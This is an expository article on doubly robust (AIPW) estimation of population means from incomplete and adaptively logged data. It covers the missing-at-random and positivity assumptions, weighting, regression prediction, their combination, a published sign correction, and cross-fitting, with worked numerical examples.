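# Doubly robust estimation of means from incomplete and adaptively collected data

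## Estimating a mean when some outcomes are never seen

Doubly robust estimation is a method for estimating a population mean when some outcomes are missing. It combines a model of the probability of observing an outcome with a model that predicts the outcome, and the estimate converges to the true mean if either model is correct. Its standard form is called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). Survey statisticians and biostatisticians developed the method, and engineers now also use it to evaluate automated decisions from logged data.

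*Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data* (Seaman and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses a household survey in India to illustrate how much missing outcomes can matter. Of 49,700 sexually active men, 3 percent refused to say whether they had paid for sex in the past year, and 0.9 percent of those who answered said that they had. The men who refused were more likely to be young, unmarried and unemployed. A doubly robust estimate built on 24 recorded variables put the share among all the men at 1.1 percent. The correction was much larger among unmarried men, 18 percent of whom refused. Of those who answered, 6.9 percent reported paying, while the estimate for all unmarried men was 12.3 percent. This implies a share of about 37 percent among the unmarried men who refused, but that figure was never observed, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions and models behind it.

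### The set-up and a running example

Suppose an analyst has n cases drawn from a population. Each case i has a context Xᵢ, the information recorded for everyone, such as age or marital status. The analyst observes the outcome Yᵢ for only some cases. The indicator Rᵢ is 1 if Yᵢ is observed and 0 if it is missing. Censoring means losing an outcome, whether through refusal, dropout or someone taking a different action. The propensity π(X) is the probability that R equals 1 given the context, and the censoring probability is 1 − π(X). The mean outcome among cases with context X is m(X). A hat marks an estimate, so π̂ and m̂ are the fitted propensity and outcome models.

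The target is μ = E(Y), the mean over the whole population. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated studies of the same size equals μ, and consistent if it converges to μ as the sample grows.

The obvious estimate is the average of the observed outcomes. It converges to the mean among observed cases, which differs from the population mean whenever the chance of observing a case rises or falls with its outcome. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, constructed an artificial population in which half the cases respond. The mean is 200 among respondents, 220 among the rest and 210 overall. The error of 10 is only a quarter of the population's standard deviation, but it was enough to ruin confidence intervals built around the observed average.

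A smaller example is easier to carry in the head. Two kinds of case are equally common, outcomes are successes (1) or failures (0), and 1,000 cases turn out exactly as the probabilities would have it:

| Kind of case | Cases | Mean outcome m | Propensity π | Outcomes observed | Successes observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 400 | 320 |
| Second | 500 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100 | 40 |

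The true mean is 0.6, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4. The average of the observed outcomes is 360/500, or 0.72, because four fifths of them come from the more successful kind. The average would still be 0.72 with a million cases. When the context explains all of the link between outcome and observation, the error is the covariance of π(X) and m(X) divided by the average propensity, here 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. The error is zero if either the propensity or the mean outcome is the same for everyone.

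### The decision-maker's version

A website that picks an advertisement for each visitor has the same gap in its records. Its operator learns whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether they would have clicked on the others. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a contextual bandit, a repeated decision in which the decision-maker sees a context, chooses one action A, and observes only that action's reward. A doctor likewise sees how a patient fares on one treatment but not on the alternatives.

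In the notation above, fix one action a, let Y be the reward that a would bring, and set R = 1 in the rounds where A = a. In every other round, Y is missing. The propensity becomes π(a | X), the probability of taking a in context X, and the mean outcome becomes m(X, a). The running example then describes an advertisement that the site showed to 80 percent of one kind of visitor and 20 percent of the other. Its click rate in the log is 0.72, but it would be 0.6 if every visitor saw the advertisement. Kang and Schafer apply the same translation to medical treatments. Each patient has one potential outcome with the treatment and another without it, and one of the two is always missing, so any method for missing outcomes can estimate the two means separately.

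A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The logging policy is the one that collected the data, and the target policy is the one whose mean reward the analyst wants; "always take a" is the simplest target. Here the decision-maker often has a real advantage over the survey analyst. A site's engineers may know the logging policy exactly, having written it, whereas nobody knows a man's probability of refusing a question. (If the logging policy changes in response to earlier rewards, the propensities depend on the history, meaning everything on record before the current round. Such adaptive data collection brings difficulties of its own, and for now the propensities do not react to results.)

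Estimating a mean under an action also requires that the action was carried out as intended, a requirement that doesn't arise with plain nonresponse. Epidemiologists call this "consistency", which is unrelated to the consistency of estimators. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, gives the example of a fictitious prenatal programme, with neonatal mortality of 2.3 per 1,000 births in hospitals that used it and 2.6 in hospitals that did not. The 2.3 measures mortality under the programme only if those hospitals ran it as intended.

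### Missing at random

Neither a survey nor a log contains the missing outcomes, so something has to license a step from the observed cases to the others. The usual licence is the assumption that outcomes are missing at random: given the recorded context, whether an outcome is observed does not depend on the outcome itself. In symbols,

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X) = π(X).

Within each context, observed and unobserved cases therefore have the same mean outcome m(X). Labrecque calls the corresponding condition for actions conditional exchangeability.

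The term "missing at random" suggests more randomness than its definition requires. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale to explain data that are missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). If the battery dies, the lost weights are MCAR. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces and the surface is recorded, the weights are MAR. If it fails more often under heavy objects, they are MNAR, and the analyst may have no way to notice.

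Rubin (1976) introduced the term "missing at random" in *Inference and Missing Data*, and statisticians have since used it in two senses. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred. Under that definition, a dataset with no missing values is always missing at random, even if large values were likely to be missing. Claims about repeated samples, such as unbiasedness and consistency, need a stronger version that holds for every pattern that could have occurred. The equation above is the stronger version.

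The data cannot confirm the assumption, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) calls Rubin's version untestable. In the running example, 500 of the 1,000 cases have no outcome. If all of those were failures, the mean would be 0.36, and if all were successes, it would be 0.86. Every value in between fits the observed data equally well, so the estimate of 0.6 depends on the assumption.

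An analyst can think about why outcomes go missing and record the reasons. Including every available variable in the context, as is commonly advised, can backfire, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. Suppose one hidden factor affects both the outcome and some recorded variable, while a second hidden factor affects both refusal and that same variable. Outcome and refusal are unrelated in the whole population, but they become related among people with the same value of the recorded variable, because in that group a high value of one hidden factor tends to go with a low value of the other. It is safer to include only the fully recorded variables that causally affect the outcome or its missingness. Some special cases aside, this set makes the data missing at random if any set of recorded variables does. In a Stockholm health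 cohort, this was a reason to leave out income, and including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

Violating the missingness assumption does not always cause large bias. In simulations for *Estimation and Inference for Win Measures with Multiple Ordinal Endpoints* (2026), the chance of observing one endpoint depended on the value of another, contrary to the assumption, but the bias stayed fairly small once the estimators adjusted for covariates. This is only mildly reassuring, because the result holds for the simulated scenarios and an analyst with real missing data does not know which scenario applies.

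### Positivity

Even if observed and unobserved cases of a kind are alike, some of them must be observed. Positivity requires every kind of case that counts towards the mean to have a propensity above zero, and in practice π(X) must stay above some fixed positive number. The condition is a little weaker for a target policy, because the logging policy only needs to have had some chance of taking an action where the target policy might take it.

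Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish events that are impossible for some people from events that are possible but absent from the sample. A patient with a penicillin allergy will, barring a medical error, never receive penicillin, however large the sample. In other cases the probability is small but above zero, and the sample happens to contain no example. Their illustration includes a group of 15 people, all of whom took the action. This could happen if people of that kind must take it, or if 1 percent of them do not, and only outside knowledge can distinguish the two possibilities.

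When cases are unobserved by chance, an analyst can collect more data, or use a model that borrows from similar cases and accept the further assumption that the model's form is right. When observation is impossible in principle, the honest options are to drop those cases from the population of interest, report bounds, or state that the answer for them is an extrapolation. Published studies often don't discuss the problem. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity, while 25 never mentioned exchangeability.

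### Averaging predictions

With both assumptions in place, the mean can be written in two ways that involve only observable quantities, as Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, set out:

μ = E{ E(Y | X, R = 1) } = E{ R·Y / π(X) }.

Each expression suggests an estimator. The first leads to regression prediction. The analyst fits an outcome model to the observed cases, uses it to predict an outcome for every case, observed or not, and averages the predictions:

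μ̂_reg = (1/n) Σ m̂(Xᵢ).

In the running example, a correct outcome model predicts 0.8 for the first kind of case and 0.4 for the second. With 500 cases of each kind, the average prediction is 0.6. Averaging the predictions does not use the propensities, and is called the direct method in the literature on logged decisions.

The estimator relies on the outcome model being right, particularly for the cases with missing outcomes, where its errors can go unnoticed. Seaman and Vansteelandt give an example in which X takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often and the propensities are about 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02. The mean outcome is 0 at X = 0 and 1 at both other values, so the true mean is 0.67. A straight line fitted to the observed cases fits well at 0 and 1, where nearly all of them lie, but overshoots at 2, and the estimate converges to 0.94. Unless the sample is very large, there are too few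 observed cases at X = 2 to show that the relationship is not linear.

### Weighting what was observed

The second expression leads to inverse probability weighting (IPW), which averages the observed outcomes after dividing each by its propensity:

μ̂_IPW = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ·Yᵢ / π̂(Xᵢ).

An observed case with propensity 0.2 stands for five cases of its kind, itself and four whose outcomes were never seen. In the running example, the 320 observed successes of the first kind count as 320/0.8 = 400, and the 40 of the second kind count as 40/0.2 = 200. The total is 600 successes in 1,000 cases, which gives an estimated mean of 0.6.

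The proof that this works with the true propensities takes one line. Within a context X,

E{ R·Y / π(X) | X } = E(R | X) · E(Y | X) / π(X) = m(X),

and averaging m(X) over the population gives μ. Missing at random allows the split into two factors, and positivity allows the division. The idea goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, and to surveys whose designers had set the selection probabilities themselves. With ordinary nonresponse an analyst has to estimate them, often by logistic regression of R on X. A study of children and adolescents with HIV in western Kenya, *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, did something similar for patients without a viral-load result: at the first blood draw, each measured patient's weight was the inverse of the estimated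 probability of having a measurement.

Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights, Σ Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ), instead of by n. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes and often makes it more precise, but it does not correct for a wrong propensity model.

Weighting needs no outcome model, but it does need a correct propensity model. The propensity model is arguably easier to check, because R and X are recorded for every case. In Seaman and Vansteelandt's example with the bend, weighting with a correct logistic model is consistent, whereas regression prediction with a straight line is not. However, weighting can have a much higher variance. In a version of the example where the straight line is correct, with 100,000 cases, the variance of the plain weighted estimate was about eight times that of regression prediction, because a few cases at X = 2 had very large weights. Some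 of that gap is only apparent, because the smaller variance depends on assuming that the straight line is correct.

### One model, one chance

In the running example, an analyst who mistakenly leaves the context out of either the propensity model or the outcome model gets the naive average, 0.72. Half of all outcomes were observed, so a propensity model without the context sets every propensity to 0.5. Weighting then counts the 360 observed successes as 720, which gives an estimate of 0.72. An outcome model without the context predicts the observed average, 0.72, for everyone, so the average of its predictions is also 0.72.

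Bang and Robins found the same vulnerability in simulations with 500 cases and a true mean of 1. When the models were correct, weighting was off by 0.01 on average and regression prediction by less than that. Weighting underestimated the mean by 0.31 when the propensity model was wrong, and regression prediction underestimated it by 0.36 when the outcome model was wrong.

Statisticians have long disagreed about which of the two models is safer to trust. With real data an analyst can seldom be sure that either is correct, yet choosing an estimator means relying on one of them. Could a single estimator use both models and still give 0.6 if either one, but not both, is wrong?

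## Combining the two models so that one correct model is enough

The augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) estimator does this. It predicts an outcome for every case, then uses the observed outcomes to correct the average prediction:

μ̂_AIPW = (1/n) Σ { m̂(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ))·(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) }.

The expression in braces is the case's score. If the outcome is missing, R is 0 and the score is the prediction. If the outcome is observed, the score also includes the prediction error, Y − m̂(X), divided by the propensity.

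The second kind of case in the running example has a mean outcome of 0.4 and a propensity of 0.2. If both models are correct, an unobserved case scores 0.4, an observed success scores 0.4 + 0.6/0.2 = 3.4, and an observed failure scores 0.4 − 0.4/0.2 = −1.6. The last two scores don't make sense as probabilities, but the average over the 400 unobserved cases, 40 successes and 60 failures is 0.4, the true mean.

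For logged decisions the formula is the same, with π̂(a | X) and m̂(X, a) in place of π̂(X) and m̂(X). The estimated effect of one action compared with another is the difference between their estimates.

### Corrected prediction, or augmented weighting

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) sets out one way to derive the formula, which is to start from regression prediction and try to remove its bias. The bias is the average of m̂(X) − Y over the whole population. We can't compute this average directly because many values of Y are missing, but we can estimate it by weighting, as we would any other mean. Subtracting the estimated bias from the average prediction gives AIPW.

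The crude outcome model in the running example predicts 0.72 for everyone. It predicts 288 successes among the 400 observed cases of the first kind, where there were 320, and 72 among the 100 observed cases of the second kind, where there were 40. The two errors of 32 cancel, so comparing the predicted and observed totals does not reveal them. But a smaller share of the second kind was observed, so its error needs more weight. Dividing by the true propensities turns the errors into 32/0.8 = 40 successes too few and 32/0.2 = 160 too many. The net excess is 120 in 1,000 cases, or 0.12, and subtracting it from 0.72 gives a corrected estimate of 0.60.

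The same formula, with its terms rearranged, starts from weighting:

μ̂_AIPW = (1/n) Σ { Rᵢ·Yᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ) + (1 − Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ))·m̂(Xᵢ) }.

The first term is the plain weighted estimate, and the second is the augmentation that gives the method its name. With correct propensities, 1 − R/π averages to zero within every context, so the augmentation changes the estimate's variance but not its expected value. Suppose 420 cases of the first kind happen to respond instead of 400. Weighting counts them as 420/0.8 = 525 cases, although the sample contains only 500, so it overcounts successes by about 25 × 0.8 = 20. The augmentation subtracts 25 times the predicted outcome, which is also 20 if the prediction is right.

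Plain weighting is therefore AIPW with a prediction of zero for everyone, and a better prediction usually makes the estimate more precise. With the true propensities and correct predictions, the variance of AIPW over repeated samples from the running example would be about 35 percent lower than that of plain weighting. The gain was larger in the Seaman and Vansteelandt example where weighting had about eight times the variance of regression prediction, because AIPW had a little over three times. When they made the outcome almost perfectly predictable from the context, weighting had 43 times the variance of regression prediction and AIPW had 1.2 times.

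However, a bad outcome model can make the estimate less precise. The second kind of case has a mean of 0.4, so a prediction of 0.9 would increase the variance because it is further off than the zero that plain weighting implicitly uses. In large samples, AIPW is guaranteed to be at least as precise as plain weighting if both models are correct, but not if the outcome model is wrong.

### The bias is a product of two errors

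To see why one correct model is enough, treat π̂ and m̂ as fixed functions, as if the analyst had fitted them to some other dataset. Within a context X, the outcome is observed with probability π(X), and under missing at random the observed outcomes average m(X). The expected score is therefore

m̂(X) + (π(X)/π̂(X))·(m(X) − m̂(X)).

Subtracting the true mean m(X) and collecting terms leaves (1 − π(X)/π̂(X))·(m̂(X) − m(X)). Averaging over the population gives

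bias = E[ (1 − π(X)/π̂(X))·(m̂(X) − m(X)) ].

A correct propensity model makes the first factor zero in every context, and a correct outcome model does the same for the second. The bias is therefore zero if either model is correct, however bad the other is.

The running example shows all four combinations. The crude models ignore the context. One predicts 0.72 for everyone, and the other sets every propensity to 0.5.

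| Outcome model | Propensity model | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Crude | Correct | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correct | Crude | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Crude | Crude | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If the outcome model is correct, the observed prediction errors within each kind add up to zero, so AIPW's correction is zero even when the propensities are wrong. If both models are crude, the errors of +32 and −32 get the same weight and cancel, so AIPW does not correct the prediction of 0.72.

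Bang and Robins suggest comparing the three estimates as a check on the models. If AIPW differs from weighting by more than chance would explain, the propensity model is suspect, and if it differs that much from prediction, the outcome model is suspect. The check works in the second and third rows of the table. It fails in the last row, where all three estimates agree perfectly and all are wrong. Bang and Robins acknowledge that this can happen but expect it to be uncommon. It happened here because both models left out the same variable, which seems a plausible mistake.

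The product form also means that AIPW can be correct when both models are partly wrong, as long as they are wrong for different kinds of cases. Suppose the propensity model is wrong only for the first kind of case, giving 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the outcome model is wrong only for the second kind, giving 0.7 instead of 0.4. Prediction alone then gives 0.75 and weighting alone gives 0.84. AIPW still gives 0.60, because one of the two factors in the product is zero for each kind of case.

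If there were only two kinds of case, an analyst could estimate a separate propensity and mean outcome for each. All the methods would then give the same answer, and combining the models would be unnecessary. Ding leaves as an exercise the proof that prediction, weighting and AIPW are numerically identical whenever the context takes a limited number of values and the models place no restrictions on them. Separate estimates become impractical when there are too many contexts. Bang and Robins have in mind epidemiological studies with 500 to 2,000 participants and 50 to 100 recorded variables, where almost every participant has a unique context and the analyst has to assume a simpler form for both models.

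Double robustness protects against misspecifying one of the two models, but not against a failure of the missing-at-random assumption. The derivation relied on that assumption to set the mean of the observed outcomes in each context equal to m(X). If people with the same recorded context refuse more often when their outcome is high, an outcome model that fits the respondents perfectly is still wrong about those who refused, and a propensity model based on the recorded context can't correct the error.

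### Unbiased in any sample, or only in the limit

The derivation held π̂ and m̂ fixed. Whether that is legitimate determines which guarantee the analyst gets.

If the propensities are known and the outcome model comes from other data, AIPW is exactly unbiased at every sample size, even if the outcome model is badly wrong. For example, an engineer who wrote the logging policy and has an old reward model needs that model only for precision.

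Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, a reply to Kang and Schafer, add that there is essentially no other way to be exactly unbiased. When the propensities are known, every exactly unbiased estimator that ignores the order of the cases has the form

(1/n) Σ { q(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ/π(Xᵢ))·(Yᵢ − q(Xᵢ)) }

for some function q. Plain weighting sets q to zero, and the most precise choice is q = m. Exact unbiasedness has an awkward price, which is that no estimator of this form can promise to stay within the range of possible outcomes. Robins and colleagues imagine a study of 1,000 people in which one observed success has a propensity below 1/17,000. Plain weighting would then estimate a proportion of more than 17, and they doubt that any scientist would publish it on the grounds that the method is right on average.

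The argument fails if the outcome model is fitted to the same cases, because the prediction for a case then depends partly on that case's own outcome. In the extreme, a very flexible model reproduces every observed outcome exactly. The observed prediction errors are then all zero, so AIPW makes no correction, even if the predictions for the unobserved cases are poor and the propensities are accurate. Fitting the model on one part of the data and computing scores on another avoids this problem.

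When the analyst also estimates the propensities, AIPW is generally no longer exactly unbiased, and double robustness refers to consistency instead. As the sample grows, the fitted functions converge to limits, and the bias formula applies to those limits. π̂ converges to π if the propensity model is correctly specified, and m̂ converges to m if the outcome model is. Robins and colleagues give the conditions under which one correct model makes AIPW consistent and approximately normal in large samples. In a sample of 500, some bias can remain even if one model is correctly specified.

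### Two slightly wrong models

Usually neither model is exactly right, so it matters how AIPW behaves when both are a little wrong. Suppose the outcome model in the running example predicts 0.75 and 0.50 for the two kinds of case, when the true values are 0.8 and 0.4. Suppose also that the propensity model gives 0.70 and 0.25, when the true values are 0.8 and 0.2.

| Kind of case | 1 − π/π̂ | m̂ − m | Product |
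|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.143 | −0.05 | 0.007 |
| Second | 0.200 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The average of the two products is about 0.014, so AIPW converges to 0.614. Prediction alone converges to 0.625, a bias of 0.025, and weighting alone to 0.617, a bias of 0.017. The improvement is modest here but grows as the models get better. Halving the errors in both columns would halve the bias of prediction alone and cut the bias of AIPW to a quarter.

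Another of Ding's exercises shows that, in general, the size of the bias is at most the root-mean-square of (π − π̂)/π̂ multiplied by the root-mean-square of m̂ − m. In the example these are 0.174 and 0.079, and their product is 0.0137, just above the actual bias of 0.0136. AIPW can therefore work with models that learn slowly from data, provided that the product of their errors shrinks fast enough.

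AIPW is not guaranteed to beat the simpler estimators, because a single-model estimator's errors can cancel. If the outcome model had predicted 0.70 and 0.50, its errors of −0.10 and +0.10 would have cancelled, and prediction alone would have given exactly 0.60. AIPW with the same slightly wrong propensities would have given 0.617, because the weights would have kept the errors from cancelling.

When the fitted propensity π̂ is higher than the true propensity π, the factor 1 − π/π̂ lies between 0 and 1, so the correction removes only part of the prediction error. When π̂ is too low, the correction overshoots, and if π̂ is less than half of π, the remaining error is larger than the original. For example, if the fitted propensity for the second kind of case were 0.05 instead of the true 0.20, the factor would be −3, and a prediction error of 0.10 would become −0.30. Ding says the estimator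 may be "doubly fragile" when both models are wrong.

### How survey statisticians' formula became doubly robust

Cassel, Särndal and Wretman developed a version of the estimator, the generalised regression estimator, in 1976, long before anyone called it doubly robust. They worked with surveys whose designers had chosen the selection probabilities, so weighting alone was enough to avoid bias. They used the regression to reduce variance, and a wrong regression would only make the estimate less precise.

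Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced AIPW estimators for missing data in 1994, for problems where the analyst may have to estimate the propensities. They too were looking for efficiency. Their reasoning required a correct propensity model, and they included the outcome model to make good use of the cases with missing outcomes. *Doubly Robust Estimation*, a chapter of Oxford lecture notes, credits the formula for a mean to a 1995 paper by Robins and Rotnitzky.

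In 1999, Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins noticed that the same estimator is also consistent when the propensity model is wrong and the outcome model is right. The name "doubly robust" came later, as Keil, Mooney and colleagues (2018) point out in *Resolving an Apparent Paradox in Doubly Robust Estimators*, and some early papers use "doubly protected" instead. Two groups of statisticians had arrived at the estimator while trying to reduce variance, rather than to protect against a wrong model, which may explain why its behaviour when both models are wrong received little attention at first.

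### Getting the same protection from an ordinary regression

The 1999 paper also showed that an analyst can obtain a doubly robust estimate without computing the correction at all. The recipe has three steps:

1. Fit the propensity model and compute 1/π̂(X) for every case.
2. Fit the outcome model to the observed cases, with 1/π̂(X) as an additional covariate.
3. Use this enlarged model to predict an outcome for every case, and average the predictions.

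This looks like regression prediction with an odd extra variable, and it is not obvious why it should protect against a wrong outcome model. The explanation lies in how regression software fits a model. Least squares chooses coefficients that make the residuals uncorrelated with every covariate, in the sense that the sum of covariate times residual is zero. Maximum likelihood does the same in logistic regression. For the extra covariate, this condition reads

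Σ (Rᵢ/π̂(Xᵢ))·(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ)) = 0,

where m̂ is the enlarged model. The left-hand side is n times the correction term in AIPW. The fitting procedure has forced the correction to zero, so the average prediction already equals the AIPW estimate computed from the enlarged model, and it inherits double robustness.

In the running example, the crude outcome model has only an intercept. We can add the inverse of the true propensity as a covariate, which is 1.25 for the first kind of case and 5 for the second. The regression then predicts 0.8 for the first kind and 0.4 for the second, and the average is 0.60. With the crude propensity model, the added covariate is 2 for everyone, which adds nothing to an intercept, so the estimate stays at 0.72.

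Robins and colleagues point out that, by the same algebra, if 1/π(X) is a linear function of the covariates already in a linear regression, least squares makes the correction term zero without any extra covariate. Ordinary regression prediction is therefore doubly robust, since it is enough for either the outcome regression or a linear model for the inverse propensity to be correct. They add that hardly anyone would choose such a propensity model, since it doesn't keep the propensities between 0 and 1.

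*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) recommends the covariate form as a way to make a complicated-looking estimator very easy to implement. With logistic regression, this form also keeps an estimated proportion between 0 and 1, whereas the AIPW formula can give values outside that range.

The weakness of the covariate form is that it has to predict outcomes for unobserved cases whose covariate 1/π̂(X) may be enormous. Plain weighting never uses those values, because it divides only by the propensities of observed cases. *A Bayesian view of doubly robust causal inference* (2017) warns that the resulting estimates can be extremely variable, even compared with weighting. A simulation in *AIPW Estimation via Regression*, a set of course notes from McGill University, supports this. It drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 cases and estimated a treatment effect of 2.6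 using the true propensities. With a correct outcome model, the covariate form and the direct AIPW formula had almost the same variance. When the outcome model was left out, the covariate form had more than twice the variance of the direct formula, and its average error was 0.13, compared with 0.03.

Alternatively, one can keep the original covariates and fit the outcome model by weighted regression, giving each observed case the weight 1/π̂(X). If the model has an intercept, this also makes the correction term zero. Seaman and Vansteelandt report that weighting usually performs better than adding the extra covariate when the original outcome model is wrong.

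### A sign error in the treatment-effect version

The covariate form needs more care when the target is the difference between two actions. Let A be 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and let π(X) be the probability of the first, with estimate π̂(X). Scharfstein and colleagues added two covariates to a joint model for both actions, A/π̂(X) and (1 − A)/(1 − π̂(X)). In 2005, Bang and Robins proposed saving a coefficient by adding only the sum of these covariates, which is the inverse of the estimated probability of the action the person received.

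The proposal does not work as printed, because least squares with the summed covariate makes the two actions' correction terms sum to zero. A treatment effect is a difference between two means, so the difference between the correction terms has to be zero instead.

In the running example, a website has two advertisements and two equally common kinds of visitor. The first kind clicks on either advertisement 80 percent of the time and the second kind 40 percent, so the true difference between the advertisements is zero. The site shows the first advertisement to 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, and shows the other advertisement to everyone else. The observed click rates are then 0.72 and 0.48. The first advertisement appears better by 0.24 only because it was shown mostly to visitors who click more often.

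Adding the printed covariate can fail to correct an outcome model that contains only the advertisement and not the kind of visitor, even when the covariate is computed from the true propensities. The covariate equals 1.25 for visitors who saw the advertisement usual for their kind and 5 for the rest. Visitors with the higher value click less among those who saw the first advertisement and more among those who saw the second. The regression has one coefficient for both groups, and the two patterns cancel, so the estimated coefficient is zero. The estimated difference is therefore 0.24, the same as with no adjustment.

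The remedy is a minus sign. The covariate should be

A/π̂(X) − (1 − A)/(1 − π̂(X)),

which some authors call the "clever covariate". Its values for the second advertisement are −1.25 and −5, so the pattern now runs the same way in both groups. The regression fits all four click rates exactly, and the estimated difference is zero.

Bang and Robins published a one-page notice in the same journal, *Correction to “Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models”* (2008). The McGill notes give the single-covariate method with the minus sign and show that it converges to the same value as AIPW. Readers working from the 2005 article should use either the method with the minus sign or the original pair of covariates. The error does not affect the estimator of a single mean, which has only one correction term.

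The wrong sign may have affected the original article's treatment-effect simulation. The true effect was 2, and when only the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust estimator was off by −0.09 on average, while weighting with the same correct propensities was off by −0.01. Over 1,000 runs, −0.09 is about five times what chance alone would typically produce. Small-sample bias could also have contributed.

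### The 2005 simulation of a mean with missing outcomes

Bang and Robins also tried the doubly robust estimator in the simulation where weighting and regression prediction each failed when its model was wrong. Each of 1,000 runs had 500 cases with three recorded variables, V₁, V₂ and V₃, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The outcome was normal with variance 1 and mean V₁² + 2.5V₂ + 3V₂V₃, so the population mean was 1. The probability of observing the outcome was 0.5 for cases with V₁ above zero and V₂ below zero, which tended to have low outcomes, and 0.27 for all others. About two thirds of the outcomes were therefore missing.

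The wrong outcome model used V₁ and V₂² as covariates, squaring V₂ instead of V₁ and omitting the interaction. The wrong propensity model used only the signs of V₁ and V₃, although V₃ does not affect whether an outcome is observed. The doubly robust estimator was the covariate form.

| Estimator | Average error | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, correct model | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Weighting, wrong model | −0.31 | 0.12 |
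| Regression prediction, correct model | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Regression prediction, wrong model | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust, both correct | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust, outcome model wrong | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust, propensity model wrong | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −0.32 | 0.12 |

When one of the two models was wrong, combining them reduced the average error from more than 0.3 to 0.02 or less. When the outcome model was correct, combining them had almost no effect on the variance, which was 0.04 either way. When the outcome model was wrong, the combined estimator was no more precise than weighting. Its variance was 0.11, a standard deviation of 0.33, so the estimate from a single study could still easily be off by as much as the bias that the method had removed.

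Ding's textbook reports a similar experiment on a treatment effect, also with 500 cases per sample. When the propensity model was wrong, the average error was −0.76 for weighting and −0.01 for the doubly robust estimator. A wrong outcome model mattered much less in this experiment. Regression prediction then had an average error of only −0.05, which left little for the propensity model to correct.

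In both experiments the "correct" model had exactly the form that generated the data, which an analyst can't count on outside a simulation. Bang and Robins concede that in practice every model is wrong to some degree, but they still recommend routine use of doubly robust estimators, because the bias will be small if either model is nearly correct. The product formula supports this claim as long as the fitted propensities are not far below the true ones. When both models were wrong, Bang and Robins's estimator did no better than weighting, and Kang and Schafer soon gave an example in which it did much worse than regression prediction.

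## Fitting the models and computing a standard error

An analyst can fit each model with a flexible learner, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or the lasso (a regression that sets many of its coefficients to zero), instead of specifying a formula. AIPW can use predictions from any learner, but whether the standard error is valid then depends on how the analyst fits the models.

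### The procedure

For independent cases, the steps are:

1. Choose a learner for each model. The propensity learner predicts R from X using all cases, and the outcome learner predicts Y from X using only the observed ones.
2. Divide the cases at random into a few folds of equal size, often five or ten.
3. Set one fold aside and fit both models to the rest, including any tuning.
4. Use the fitted models to compute the score of every case in the fold that was set aside.
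5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other folds, until every case has a score from models that never saw it.
6. Average the n scores to get the estimate.
7. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by √n to get the standard error. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95 percent confidence interval.

Steps 2 to 5 are cross-fitting. Kennedy (2022), *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning*, reviews the theory behind the procedure. Its title combines several of the field's names for the same ideas.

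In the running example with 1,000 cases and two correct models, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.86. The standard error is therefore 0.027, and the interval runs from 0.547 to 0.653. More than 80 percent of the variance comes from the 100 observed cases of the second kind, because the score multiplies their prediction errors by five.

To compare two actions, the analyst computes both scores for every case, takes the difference, and applies steps 6 and 7 to the differences. The two estimates use the same cases, so it would be wrong to combine their standard errors as if the estimates were independent.

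### What goes wrong without splitting

Without sample splitting, an analyst uses each outcome both to fit the outcome model and to measure that model's error, which Kennedy calls "double-dipping".

Suppose the records in the running example include a date of birth and a postcode, so that every case is unique. If a very flexible outcome learner memorises the observed outcomes, AIPW loses its correction, as before, and the estimated standard error is also wrong. Suppose the learner gives each unobserved case the outcome of the most similar observed case, which is always of the same kind. Every score is then 0 or 1, and the estimated standard error is about 0.015, as if the analyst had seen all 1,000 outcomes. The true standard error is at least 0.027, so the interval is little more than half as wide as it should be.

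A propensity learner can also memorise the data. If it assigns a propensity of 1 to everyone who responded and 0 to everyone else, each observed case gets a weight of 1 and represents only itself. With the crude outcome model, which predicts 0.72 for everyone, the observed cases contribute 360 successes and the 500 unobserved cases contribute another 360 predicted successes. The estimate is 0.72, the same as the naive average.

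Cross-fitting prevents this because each model predicts outcomes only in a fold that was not used to fit it. An overfitted model will still predict badly there, but its errors now show up in the correction and the standard error.

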